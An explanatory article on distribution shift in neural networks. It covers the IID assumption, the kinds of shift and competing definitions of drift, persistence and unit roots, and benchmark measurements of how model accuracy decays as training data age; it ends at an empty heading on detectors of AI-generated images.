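# Non-stationary data and neural networks: detecting, representing and adapting to distribution shift

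## How networks are trained, and what it means for data to be stationary

Data are *stationary* if their statistical properties do not change over time. Distribution shift, which some researchers call "drift", is a change over time in the probability distribution that data come from. It is a problem for neural networks because engineers usually train a network on past data and then run it on data that arrive later. For example, spammers change their wording after a spam filter is released, and an X-ray model built in August may still be in use during a winter epidemic.

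Much of what a network does when its data change follows from the way people train it.

### Fitting a network to data

Each training example pairs an input x, such as a chest X-ray, with a label y, such as a physician's diagnosis. A joint probability distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of input and label occurs. We can observe only a sample from P.

A network is a function f that turns an input into a prediction. The prediction depends on adjustable numbers called weights, written w, of which large networks have billions. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. For numerical labels a common choice is the squared error, (y − f(x))². Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

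L(w) = (1/n) · [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n]

This is a plain average, so an example from ten years ago counts as much as one from yesterday, and the order of the examples doesn't change the result.

The search method is gradient descent. The gradient of L is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program repeatedly computes the gradient and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. An exact gradient needs a pass over the whole dataset, which is too much computation for every step. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the arithmetic for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. Ninety passes in random batches of 256 images yield 450,000 steps, and the same number of exact steps would take 5,000 times the computation. A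 gradient from a random batch is noisy but correct on average. The software gets random batches by shuffling the dataset at the start of each pass and cutting it into pieces.

Shuffling matters a lot in practice because, if the records were in date order, each batch would pull the weights towards whatever was typical of one particular week. A similar problem occurs when training language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a single long document, left in one run, can dominate several adjacent batches and produce periodic dips in the loss and spikes in the gradient. Cutting long documents into pieces and scattering them with a global shuffle made training smoother and slightly more efficient. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes a compact text model, reports shuffling the source files before selecting from them, so that the selection is a representative sample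 "rather than a chronological prefix", and then shuffling again.

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) objects to shuffling in general. It argues that machine learning took random ordering from classical statistics, where it makes proofs tractable, and that children learn language from far less data partly because they encounter related things close together in time. This account of its origins may be right, but the Beam result suggests that shuffling also has engineering benefits, so convenience in proofs can't be the only reason it persists.

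### Independent and identically distributed

Low error on old examples need not carry over to new ones. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC) illustrate this with an adversary who takes the training data and flips every label. To expect low error on new examples, we have to assume some link between them and the training examples. The most common assumption is that all the examples are *independent and identically distributed* (IID). "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same P(x, y). "Independent" means that no example influences another, so their order carries no information.

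Under this assumption, a trained network's error on examples held out from training estimates its average error on all further data from the same distribution. The uncertainty in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of held-out examples. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, about 10,000 examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Learning theory also offers guarantees in advance, without held-out data, but for deep networks these can require trillions of examples when thousands are often enough, so practitioners mostly rely on the test set instead.

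A network that does well on held-out data will have low average error on new data from the same distribution, though it may still do terribly on rare inputs. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* notes that if the distribution can change between training and use, we can't conclude anything about new data without a further assumption.

Few people think the assumption is literally true. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, call it "neither testable nor believed to be true in practice". "Neither testable" is a little strong, since anyone can check whether this year's records resemble last year's. But a test on past data can't show whether future data will be similar, which is what matters to someone deploying a network. The text that language models learn from fails even the test on past data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three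 training corpora built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that over the years documents grew longer and the mix of topics moved steadily away from where it began.

IID data are always stationary, but data can also be stationary when values depend on earlier ones, as long as the pattern of dependence doesn't change over time. De Silva and colleagues use a sequence of zeros and ones in which each value repeats the previous one with a fixed probability. The values are not independent, but the rule that generates them never changes, and in the long run zeros and ones each make up half the sequence.

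### Three ways for a distribution to change

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is the frequency of each input, and P(y|x) is the frequency of each label among examples with that input. P(y) is the frequency of each label, and P(x|y) is the frequency of each input among examples with that label. Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes and which stays the same.

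**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input.) Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then receives cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the correct labels have not changed, but the network may get them wrong because its training data included no cartoons.

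**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model trained on patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but more patients have it. They suggest the true rate is probably above 5%, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases.

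**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input now calls for a different label. For example, as fashions change, the correct label for the same photograph of a coat can go from "stylish" to "dated" within a few years. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon, the name comes from early AI researchers, who borrowed from psychology and described a classifier as learning a "concept" such as *circle* or *triangle*. If the concept changed, so did the correct mapping from inputs to labels.

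The three kinds of shift can overlap. In a simpler pneumonia model with invented numbers, 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, about 0.9% of those who cough have it; if 5% have pneumonia, 32% of those who cough do. P(y|x) has risen more than thirtyfold, although the way the disease produces coughs, P(x|y), hasn't changed. Under the looser definition, which counts any change in P(y|x) as concept shift, this is both label shift and concept shift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) avoid the overlap with a stricter definition. Where the input determines the label, concept shift means that P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. Where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, it means that P(x|y) changes and P(y) does not. They also found "covariate shift"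 used for changes that leave P(y|x) alone and, in one paper, for changes that alter it, so readers of the older literature need to check which definition a paper uses.

### Weights and context

After training, a network can hold information about the present in two places, its weights and its input.

The weights normally stay fixed after training. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a cat detector built into a smart cat door, which is installed in a customer's home and never updated again. Its weights can only encode information about the world up to the time of the last training example. If the input is a single undated photograph, the network has only that photograph and its weights to work from.

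A language model's input is called its *context*, and it may include today's news or a handful of worked examples. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, point out that language models pick up new patterns from examples in the context even when those patterns never appeared in training. They also show that, for the transformer design that most language models use, running the model with the context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context after a small adjustment to some of the weights. The stored weights never change, so the effect is gone once the text leaves the context.

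*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and follows the present moment but forms no new long-term memories. The comparison is apt for a model whose weights are frozen, though engineers can resume training, which brings its own problems. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures the two stores in the same unit, the number of bits each saves the model when it predicts answers to held-out questions.

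A network can have recent evidence in its context and still predict from its weights. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) examined this in theory and in a small transformer trained on synthetic data. It found that a model learns to predict from context for inputs too rare to learn into the weights, given enough varied training data in which the context helps. With longer training on those inputs, predictions from the weights become more confident, and the model shifts back to using them.

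### A relation that flips halfway

For example, suppose the input x is a number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is y = x in the first half of the data and y = −x in the second half. Each half is a *regime*, a stretch of time with one distribution, and the moment between them is a *change point*. P(x) is the same throughout, so this is concept shift even on the strict definition.

Now shuffle everything and fit a line y = ax by least squares, that is, by minimising the mean squared error. On examples from the first half the error is (x − ax)², which averages (1 − a)² because x has variance 1. On the second half it averages (1 + a)². The whole dataset therefore gives

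½(1 − a)² + ½(1 + a)² = 1 + a²

which is smallest at a = 0. The fitted line is flat, the model predicts zero for every input, and its mean squared error is 1. A model that knew which half it was in would use slope 1 or −1 and make no errors at all.

A bigger network does not help, because the best prediction for any given x under squared error is the average of its labels. Here half of those labels are x and half are −x, so the average is zero. The IID guarantee still holds, since the error on a randomly held-out tenth of the shuffled data will also be about 1. But the model is useless because it predicts zero for every x.

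Shuffling removed the order of the data, which would have revealed the change. Plotted against time, y/x is a row of 1s followed by a row of −1s, but after the shuffle the 1s and −1s appear in random order. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, make the same complaint about machine learning in general. They write that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and that it destroys evidence of how a distribution varies across sources and conditions of collection. Their example is MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would match.

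Training in date order does not solve the problem by itself. Gradient descent run through the first half and then the second would end with a slope near −1. That slope fits perfectly while the second regime lasts, but its mean squared error would be 4 on data from the first regime and 2 over both halves together, twice that of the flat line. If there is a real chance that the old regime will return, predicting zero is safer.

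Adding the missing information to the input, for example as a date, does help. Shuffling changes the order of the examples but not their contents, so if each one includes a marker h, equal to 1 in the first half of the data and −1 in the second, a network can learn the exact rule y = hx from fully shuffled data. Shuffling may even make a network more likely to use such a marker. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) notes that chronological and shuffled training minimise the same overall objective, but that a record's year is much less useful for prediction in a chronological window, where neighbouring records mostly share it, than in a shuffled one.

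De Silva and colleagues analyse a close variant of the flip, in which a yes-or-no label is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd time steps and 0.8 at even ones. A predictor that ignores time is wrong half the time, while one that alternates between two rules achieves the lowest possible error rate, 20%. This problem is easier than the flip because the alternation repeats forever and a learner can extrapolate it, whereas knowing the date helps little with a regime that has never occurred before.

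The other option is to give the network context, in the form of one recent labelled pair (x′, y′) alongside the new input. The ratio y′/x′ is 1 or −1 and identifies the regime, so the prediction x · y′/x′ is exact except just after the change point, when the recent pair is out of date. But a network can learn to use the ratio only if its training contexts contain pairs that were neighbours in time. If engineers shuffle the individual examples before assembling the contexts, the ratio is unrelated to the current regime, and the best prediction is again zero. The level at which they shuffle therefore matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline that shuffles pieces of text globally but keeps the order within each piece, and the model attends only to words within the same document. The training data can still reflect a change that unfolds within one piece, but the order of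 one document relative to another is lost unless the text gives a date.

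## What counts as a distribution shift

A relation that flips halfway through the data is a clear case of distribution shift. It is less clear whether the underlying distribution has changed when coat sales rise every winter, or when a share price moves away from its old level and never returns.

The usual definition of distribution shift compares data from different time steps. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026), for example, defines a shift as a change in the data's distribution from one time step to the next. But the time steps depend on when someone chooses to take measurements, so whether a shift has occurred can depend on the measurement schedule. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) instead bases its definition on the process that produces the data.

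### Dependence between data and time

The definition uses a distribution over observation times, P(t), and a distribution of the data at each time, P(z|t), where z is whatever the observer records, either an input alone or an input with its label. To sample the process, one draws a time from P(t) and then z from P(z|t). The process has a shift if two times drawn independently from P(t) have a nonzero chance of having different data distributions. Differences at times with zero probability don't count, since nobody could collect data from them.

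It follows that a process has a shift if and only if data and time are statistically dependent, which *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) first proved. If the data have the same distribution P(z) at every time, then P(z, t) = P(t) · P(z), which is what independence means. Conversely, if data and time are independent, then P(z|t) = P(z) at every time that anyone could sample.

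In the flip example, x and y always have the same sign before the change point, halfway through the data, and never after it. Signs therefore match in half of all data points. If data and time were independent, only a quarter of all points would have matching signs and fall in the first half, but half do. The inputs alone do not shift, because a quarter of all points have a positive x and fall in the first half, as independence requires.

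The theorem lets engineers detect shift with standard independence tests. It also applies when t is not clock time. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) mentions data that differ between locations or sensors, and both cases fit the same definition if t stands for the place or device.

The journal version of *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) similarly describes concept shift as dependence of the label on time *given the input*. If P(y|x) never changes, knowing the date adds no information about the label once the input is known. In the flip example, an input of 2 has two possible labels, 2 and −2, and the date determines which is correct. In the cats and cartoons example, the date doesn't help, because a cartoon cat is a cat in any year. An input–label pair is independent of time exactly when the input is independent of time and the label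 is independent of time given the input. Every shift therefore involves a change in the inputs, in the relation of label to input, or in both.

### Abrupt, incremental, gradual and recurring shifts

Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (Read, 2018) describes each form by how the parameters of the true rule change. In the flip example, the only parameter is the slope a in y = ax, which starts at 1 and ends at −1.

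In an *abrupt* shift, the slope is 1 before the change point and −1 after it. In an *incremental* shift, the slope moves from 1 to −1 in small steps. In a *gradual* shift, the slope is always either 1 or −1, but during the transition each example follows the new rule with probability α, which rises from 0 to 1. A *recurring* shift brings back an old distribution. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives the example of public transport, which people use differently on weekdays and at weekends.

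Gradual and incremental shifts limit a model's accuracy in different ways. Halfway through an incremental shift, the slope is 0, so every label is 0 and a model that knows the date can predict it exactly. Halfway through a gradual shift, half of the labels are x and half are −x. The best prediction is still 0, but its mean squared error is 1. Neither the date nor a recent labelled pair can reduce this error, because the rule is drawn independently for each example. When a fraction α of examples follow the new rule, the lowest possible error is 4α(1 − α), which is already 0.36 at α = 0.1.

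Papers don't all use "gradual" and "incremental" this way. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) and the 2023 version of Hinder and colleagues' survey use "gradual" for a mixture of old and new, as Read does. The journal version of the survey calls that mixture "incremental" instead. Other papers treat the two as one category.

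How abrupt a shift looks also depends on how often people measure. If a factory changes its process over one afternoon, the change looks abrupt in daily records but gradual in records made every second.

### One source sampled at two rates

Suppose a sensor gives faulty readings during 1% of the year. Ten readings taken at random times have a 90% chance of missing the faulty period, while 1,000 are almost certain to catch it. If we compare only the distributions behind the readings taken, the small sample will usually have no shift and the large one will almost always have one, though both come from the same sensor in the same year. Hinder and colleagues introduced P(t) to avoid this. Under their definition, the process has a shift whether or not the readings include the faulty period.

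The schedule still matters because it is part of the process. If the sensor is faulty only at night and an engineer always reads it at noon, night has zero probability under P(t) and there is no shift. If the engineer switches to hourly readings, P(t) changes and there is a shift. This seems right, since a model that runs only at noon will never receive the faulty readings. But it means we can't say whether a source shifts without saying when we will observe it.

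A badly chosen pair of time windows can also hide a shift. Hinder and colleagues give the example of a normal distribution whose mean follows a sine wave. Any two windows that each cover a whole number of the wave's periods contain the same mix of data, although the data depend on time. The same group showed in 2019 that every process with a shift, even a slow one, has at least one moment where the pooled data before it and the pooled data after it have different distributions, so looking for change points makes sense in general.

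Windows can also distort the size of a change. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting the data in the middle gives two halves whose means are only about 5 apart, and each half is much more spread out than the data at any single time. They conclude that any shift a detector reports is partly a product of the windows. This is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't undermine the definition, which concerns the process and doesn't use windows.

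### Seasonal sales and hidden context

Suppose a shop predicts coat sales from price alone. At the same price, it sells far more coats in December than in July. This is concept shift, because the distribution of the label given the input changes over time. If the shop adds the month to the input, and the seasonal pattern is the same every year, the concept shift disappears, because the distribution of sales then depends only on price and month.

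The forecasting paper *Black-Mamba* (Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta, 2026) uses *explained variation* for change that the model's inputs account for. It reserves "distribution drift" for the change that remains after conditioning on everything the model can observe, and notes that daily and weekly cycles often vanish once the right calendar inputs are included. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) similarly defines shift so that only an *unforeseeable* change counts. Summers are hotter than winters every year, so under this definition the seasonal difference is part of the concept and not a shift.

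The answer is different under Hinder and colleagues' definition, because temperature does depend on the date. The disagreement is mostly about the word's purpose. An engineer watching a water network for leaks may want to hear about any change in the data, whereas someone maintaining a forecasting model cares about changes the model can't account for. The conditional definition covers the second use, as long as one lists the inputs. Adding the month as an input removes the concept shift but not the shift in the inputs, because the month is a function of the date.

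However, concept shift is impossible by definition if the input includes the exact date and time, because learning the time again adds no information. As with the flip, a date that occurs only once helps little with predicting the future. The month is more useful because it recurs, but assuming that every December is alike is still a guess. Read and Žliobaitė make the same point about a series with an upward trend. If the trend continues predictably, there is no shift in their sense, but over the long term it probably won't, and nobody can observe the true process to check.

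The month is an example of *hidden context*, a variable that affects the label but is missing from the input. Hidden context can produce concept shift even when no causal relation has changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the records leave out severity, a change in the mix of patients changes the apparent relation between treatment and recovery.

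Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones, and that doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. If a fifth of patients are severely ill, 70% of treated patients recover. If three fifths are severely ill, only 56% do. For a model whose only input is whether a patient was treated, this is a large concept shift, even though the treatment works as well as before. Adding severity to the input would remove the shift.

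Barboza and colleagues contrast this with a change in the mechanism, such as a patient becoming resistant to a drug. If the hidden variable isn't recorded, observational data alone can't show that the mechanism has stayed the same. The distinction also depends on which variables one lists. Resistance that builds up with use looks like a changed mechanism if the records contain only today's dose, but it could be a fixed function of today's dose and all previous doses.

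### Persistence and unit roots

A random walk is harder to classify, because it follows a rule that never changes and yet looks as if its average keeps moving. It belongs to a family called first-order autoregressive processes:

x_t = m + f · (x_{t−1} − m) + noise

Here m is the long-run mean and f is the *persistence*, the fraction of the last deviation from m that carries over to the next step. The noise at each step is a new random number with mean 0 and variance s².

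If f = 0.6, a disturbance shrinks to 60% of its size after one step and 36% after two. At f = 0.9 it takes nearly 7 steps to halve, and at f = 0.99 about 69. At f = 1 it never shrinks. The mean m then drops out of the equation, which becomes x_t = x_{t−1} + noise, and the process is a random walk. Statisticians call this case a *unit root*. *Analyzing Ecological Momentary Assessment Data with State-Space Models* (2023), a paper on repeated measurements of people's moods and behaviour, adds the same disturbance to a stationary series and to a random walk. The stationary series soon returns to its mean, while the random walk stays at its new level.

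A process is *weakly stationary* if its mean and variance are constant and the covariance between two values depends only on how far apart they are in time. The autoregressive process meets this definition when f is between −1 and 1, once it has run long enough for the effect of its starting point to fade. A constant variance v must satisfy v = f²v + s², which gives v = s²/(1 − f²). This is about 1.6s² at f = 0.6, 5.3s² at f = 0.9 and 50s² at f = 0.99. At f = 1 there is no solution, because each step adds s² to the variance. After t steps from a known start the variance is t · s², which grows without limit.

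In theory, then, persistence and shift are different. A process with f = 0.99 has the same distribution at every time, however far it strays from its mean. A random walk does shift in Hinder and colleagues' sense, because its variance grows, but its mean over all possible walks from the same starting point stays constant. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, complain that recent machine-learning papers use "non-stationarity" both for changes in the mean or variance and for persistence near a unit root. They also found that the embeddings of several pretrained forecasting models change smoothly as f passes 1, the unit root.

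A single short record often contains too little information to separate the two. 128 values, the record length Choi and colleagues use, give as much information about the mean as roughly 32 independent values at f = 0.6 and only about 7 at f = 0.9. With higher persistence, the series can spend most of the record on one side of its mean, and a long excursion looks just like a temporary shift.

*Frequent or Systematic Changes?* (Seo, 2020) shows that a detection method can report many abrupt changes in data that has none. Seo tested a method designed to find abrupt changes in the mean of otherwise independent data, using two processes without such changes. On 200 random walks of 500 steps each, it reported an average of 67.1 change points per walk, though the number varied widely between runs. On a process that moves in cycles because its fixed rule depends on whether the last value exceeded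 a threshold, it reported 20.4 on average. These false detections follow from the method's assumptions, under which every lasting movement is attributed to a new mean.

Real shifts can also be mistaken for persistence. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) gives an example with three genuine mean shifts and a true persistence of 0.7. A model with no shifts could account for all three with a slightly higher persistence of 0.75, and it scored slightly better than a model with shifts on a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

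If the mean has jumped, a forecaster should discard the old data and estimate the new mean. If the series is a random walk, the old data remain useful for estimating the size of the noise, and the best forecast is the last value. A model that takes the last value as an input faces no concept shift on a random walk, because the relation between one value and the next stays the same. As with the coat sales, whether the model has to adapt depends on its inputs. In finance, it often remains unclear which case applies. *Random walks* (2010) reports that tests on financial data often cannot reject the hypothesis of a unit root.

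### Are streams with shift time series?

Hinder and colleagues' definition treats observations as independent draws, each from the distribution for its own date. Read argues that observations can't be independent if the distribution shifts, and that every stream with a shift is in some way a time series. His proof uses a hidden variable C that equals 0 before the change point and 1 after it. C never returns to 0, so its value at one step helps predict its value at the next. Past examples are evidence about C and therefore about future examples, which is why one recent labelled pair is so useful in the flip example.

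The proof depends on not knowing when the change happens. Someone who knew the date of the flip in advance would learn nothing new about today's examples from yesterday's, and the examples would be independent again, though not identically distributed. So Read is right about learners, who almost never know the date, and Hinder and colleagues' definition is still consistent as a description of how the data are generated. Read doesn't think that standard time-series models can be applied to streams unchanged. Shift guarantees dependence only in the parts of the stream where it occurs, and stream learners usually update after each new label, whereas time-series models are typically built before use.

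Hinder and colleagues distinguish time series from data streams for a different reason. A thermometer gives one value at each moment, and that value is what we want to know, so its readings form a time series. In a stream of ballots, the distribution of votes matters much more than any single vote. Their definition might still work for the thermometer if "has a shift" is replaced with "is non-stationary", and Read and Žliobaitė treat the two as equivalent.

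Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) argue against this in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*. With independent data, an observer can estimate the distribution at a given time by collecting more examples from a short window around it. A single time series has only one value at each moment, and neighbouring values largely repeat the same information. A wider window adds new information, but the process may have changed within it. The average over a window therefore describes the one path that occurred, which may be quite unlike the distribution over all possible paths.

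One example is a series that starts at 1 or −1 with equal probability and switches sign once, at a random moment. Every path contains a jump, but at any given time the value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the distribution never changes. The covariance between two values also depends only on the time between them, so the process is weakly stationary. If the series starts at 1 with probability 0.7 instead, the probability of a 1 falls steadily to 0.3 and the distribution changes at every moment, although each path still has one jump.

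In another example, closer to machine learning, a labelling rule stays fixed for N steps, and then a completely new rule, chosen at random, replaces it. Averaged over all possible rules, the distribution of inputs and labels is the same at every step, so the process is stationary in the paper's sense, which requires only that the distribution at each single time be constant. Under a stricter definition based on the joint distribution over several steps, the process is not stationary, because the switches come at fixed times. If their timing were random too, the process would be stationary even under the stricter definition. In either case, a model trained on one rule would be useless after the next switch.

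Non-stationarity can also be harmless. If a series follows a sine wave with an unknown starting point, a slight bias in how the starting point is chosen makes the process non-stationary. But two observations are almost always enough to work out the starting point and predict the rest of the series perfectly.

Hinder and colleagues conclude that for dependent data, shift is "a path-wise notion", and they propose replacing stationarity with *consistency*. A path is consistent with respect to a family of models if one model fits the whole path as well as separate models fitted to its parts, however the path is divided. The flip example is inconsistent for straight lines through the origin, because a perfect fit requires two lines. If the models may also use the latest labelled pair, splitting the path barely improves the fit.

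This is close to what someone running a model wants to know, which is whether the model will need retraining. But the answer depends on the family of models. If the family contains every possible function of time, every path is consistent, for the same reason that an exact timestamp removes all concept shift. Such a family would be useless for predicting what comes next.

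## How much accuracy models lose as their training data age

Researchers usually check whether an old model still works by testing it on newer data. They can do this with historical records by training a model on data from before a cutoff date, then comparing its accuracy on later data with its accuracy on held-out examples from the training period.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, repeat this for many cutoffs to get a table of accuracies A(t, τ), where t is the date the training data end and τ is the date of the test data. They measure ageing by what they call decay, the average accuracy at τ = t minus the average accuracy over all later test dates.

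A random split hides this loss because it puts data from the same years in both the training and test sets. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured the loss in *Wild-Time* on several datasets, including Yearbook, where a model classifies portraits of American high-school students by gender. A model trained on portraits from before 1970 classified 79.5% of the later ones correctly, compared with 94.6% for a model trained on portraits from all years. Engineers who relied on a random split in 1970 would have overestimated their model's accuracy on later portraits by about 15 percentage points.

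### Old models and harder data

Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model's age. If the two classes come to look more alike, even a freshly trained model will make more mistakes. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, therefore compare the old model with one trained on the target period. This comparison splits the drop into two parts:

A(t, t) − A(t, τ) = [A(t, t) − A(τ, τ)] + [A(τ, τ) − A(t, τ)]

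The first bracket is the extra difficulty of the later period, and the second is the accuracy that retraining would recover. Iovine and colleagues report the ratio A(t, τ)/A(τ, τ), averaged over the years after training. One of their Yearbook models, trained on data from around 1970, scored about 99% on its own period and 77% on later years. That 77% was about 90% of what retrained models achieved, so retrained models must have averaged about 86%. Retraining would therefore have recovered only about 9 of the 22 points lost.

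The result depends on the reference model, though. Yearbook has only about 400 portraits per year, so a model trained on the target year alone may do badly for lack of data. Yao and colleagues also trained a model on all years. It averaged 94.6% on portraits taken after 1970, which suggests that most of them are not especially hard. Its accuracy in the worst period after 1970 was only 78.6%, so some years seem to be hard for any model.

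On satellite images, Iovine and colleagues found more accuracy loss due to the age of the training data. Over the following years, models with ordinary training were about 75% as accurate as retrained ones.

### Six tasks from Wild-Time

Yearbook is one of six tasks in the benchmark by Yao and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for predicting deaths in hospital, where it gives AUC. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 50%.

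| Task | Test set from the training period | Later test set, trained on earlier data | Later test set, trained on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic from news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject from title of scientific paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

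On every task except readmission, training on all periods recovered most of the loss. Some of the gain may come from having more training data, but difficulty alone can't explain these drops. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score.

We can't estimate from these figures how common such losses are, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets for their substantial, gradual loss. They left out a rainfall dataset on which the time split lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points (46.1% against 47.6% with training on all periods). They also left out a drug-binding dataset because its loss was too sudden. On that dataset, the correlation between predicted and true binding strength was 0.36 with the time split and 0.72 with training on all periods.

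Nor does accuracy always keep falling. On Yearbook, models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on the years 1991–1996 than on 1981–1986.

### Degradation in 91% of cases

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure how common it is for models to degrade as they age. They applied four kinds of model to 32 datasets: temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports, and the prices of 11 stocks. They report degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Only one of the four models was a neural network; the others were a linear model and two methods based on decision trees.

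The experiment simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, a model trained on a year of data ending at a random date, then made predictions for a randomly chosen later period. Vela and colleagues divided the model's mean squared error in the later period by its error on a test set from the time of training. A ratio of 1 means no ageing, and a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled.

The paper doesn't say how far the ratio had to rise to count as degradation. In a separate analysis, it calls a model accurate while the ratio stays below 2, but it doesn't connect this limit to the 91%. A model whose error rose by 5% may therefore count the same as one whose error tripled. The patterns it describes also include models whose typical error stayed low while the spread of their errors grew. The 91% is closer to the share of models that got worse in some visible way than to the share that became useless.

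Some of the increase in error was temporary. In the airport and patient data, errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle. A network trained on three months of weather data showed a stronger cycle, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year. A model trained only on winter data will do badly in summer, even if that data is recent.

Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes and varied the training date. On one dataset, a linear model stayed accurate while a neural network began to fail after a year, which shows that the choice of model matters. They conclude that ageing is separate from shift in the data, but if the distribution never changes, a model with fixed weights has the same expected error at every age. A lasting rise in average error means either that the data shifted, perhaps slowly, or that the first test was unusually easy because it came from days close to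 the training data.

### Which networks age faster

In Holzinger and Colletti's 2026 comparison, the most accurate models on Yearbook within the training period were convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns anywhere in an image. They scored about 93% and lost about 14 points on later years. A small network with no built-in assumptions about images lost only 7 points, from 69% to 62%.

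Holzinger and Colletti attribute the convolutional networks' faster decay to details that separate the classes well in one era but stop doing so as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the details responsible. The convolutional networks were still a better choice than the small network, averaging 79% on later years. Their lead disappeared only at the longest gaps, where every model was close to guessing.

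Pretrained networks lost accuracy more slowly on this task. Holzinger and Colletti froze the weights of networks pretrained on large image collections and trained only a final layer on Yearbook. These networks lost 8 to 10 points. Part of this advantage may arise because a network pretrained on modern images can recognise modern hairstyles even if its final layer was trained only on portraits from before 1950.

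The age of the training data made little difference when models sorted scientific papers from 2000–2025 into seven subjects. Most models started at an AUC of 97–98% and lost about 3 points, though DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA lost about 7. All of them used text networks whose pretraining had already covered the vocabulary. DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable model at predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, so a model that ages slowly on one task may not do so on another. Larger models didn't reliably age more slowly. On Yearbook, the smallest versions of three kinds of network lost less than the larger versions.

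Other benchmarks with time-stamped data show a steadier decline. In *Dyport*, which tests models that generate biomedical hypotheses, every model trained on data up to 2015 performed gradually worse on data from 2016 to 2022.

### Hospital records

The two hospital tasks in the table use MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records. Yao and colleagues trained models on the diagnosis and treatment codes of patients admitted in 2008–2013 and tested them on later admissions. AUC for predicting deaths in hospital fell from 90.9% to 72.9%, although the second figure varied a lot between runs. A model trained on all periods reached 91.0%, so the later patients were no harder to assess.

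Yao and colleagues mention new treatments and changing patient demographics as possible causes, but they didn't test which mattered. The model trained on all periods received no date, so if the same codes had come to imply a very different risk, its predictions would have been a compromise between the periods, like the flat line in the flip example. It lost no accuracy, which suggests covariate shift, with later patients having codes or combinations of codes that were rare before. This evidence is indirect, because a network might also infer the period from the codes.

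Accuracy on readmission fell from 73.0% to 61.3%, but training on all periods lowered it further, to 57.2%. For this task, the comparison doesn't rule out harder data as the cause of the drop, although Yao and colleagues write that it does so for the drops they report. The later period may be harder, or the relation between codes and readmission may have changed so that pooling the periods lowers accuracy.

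Both losses came to light when researchers sorted old records by date. Neither came from an alarm in a working hospital system.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

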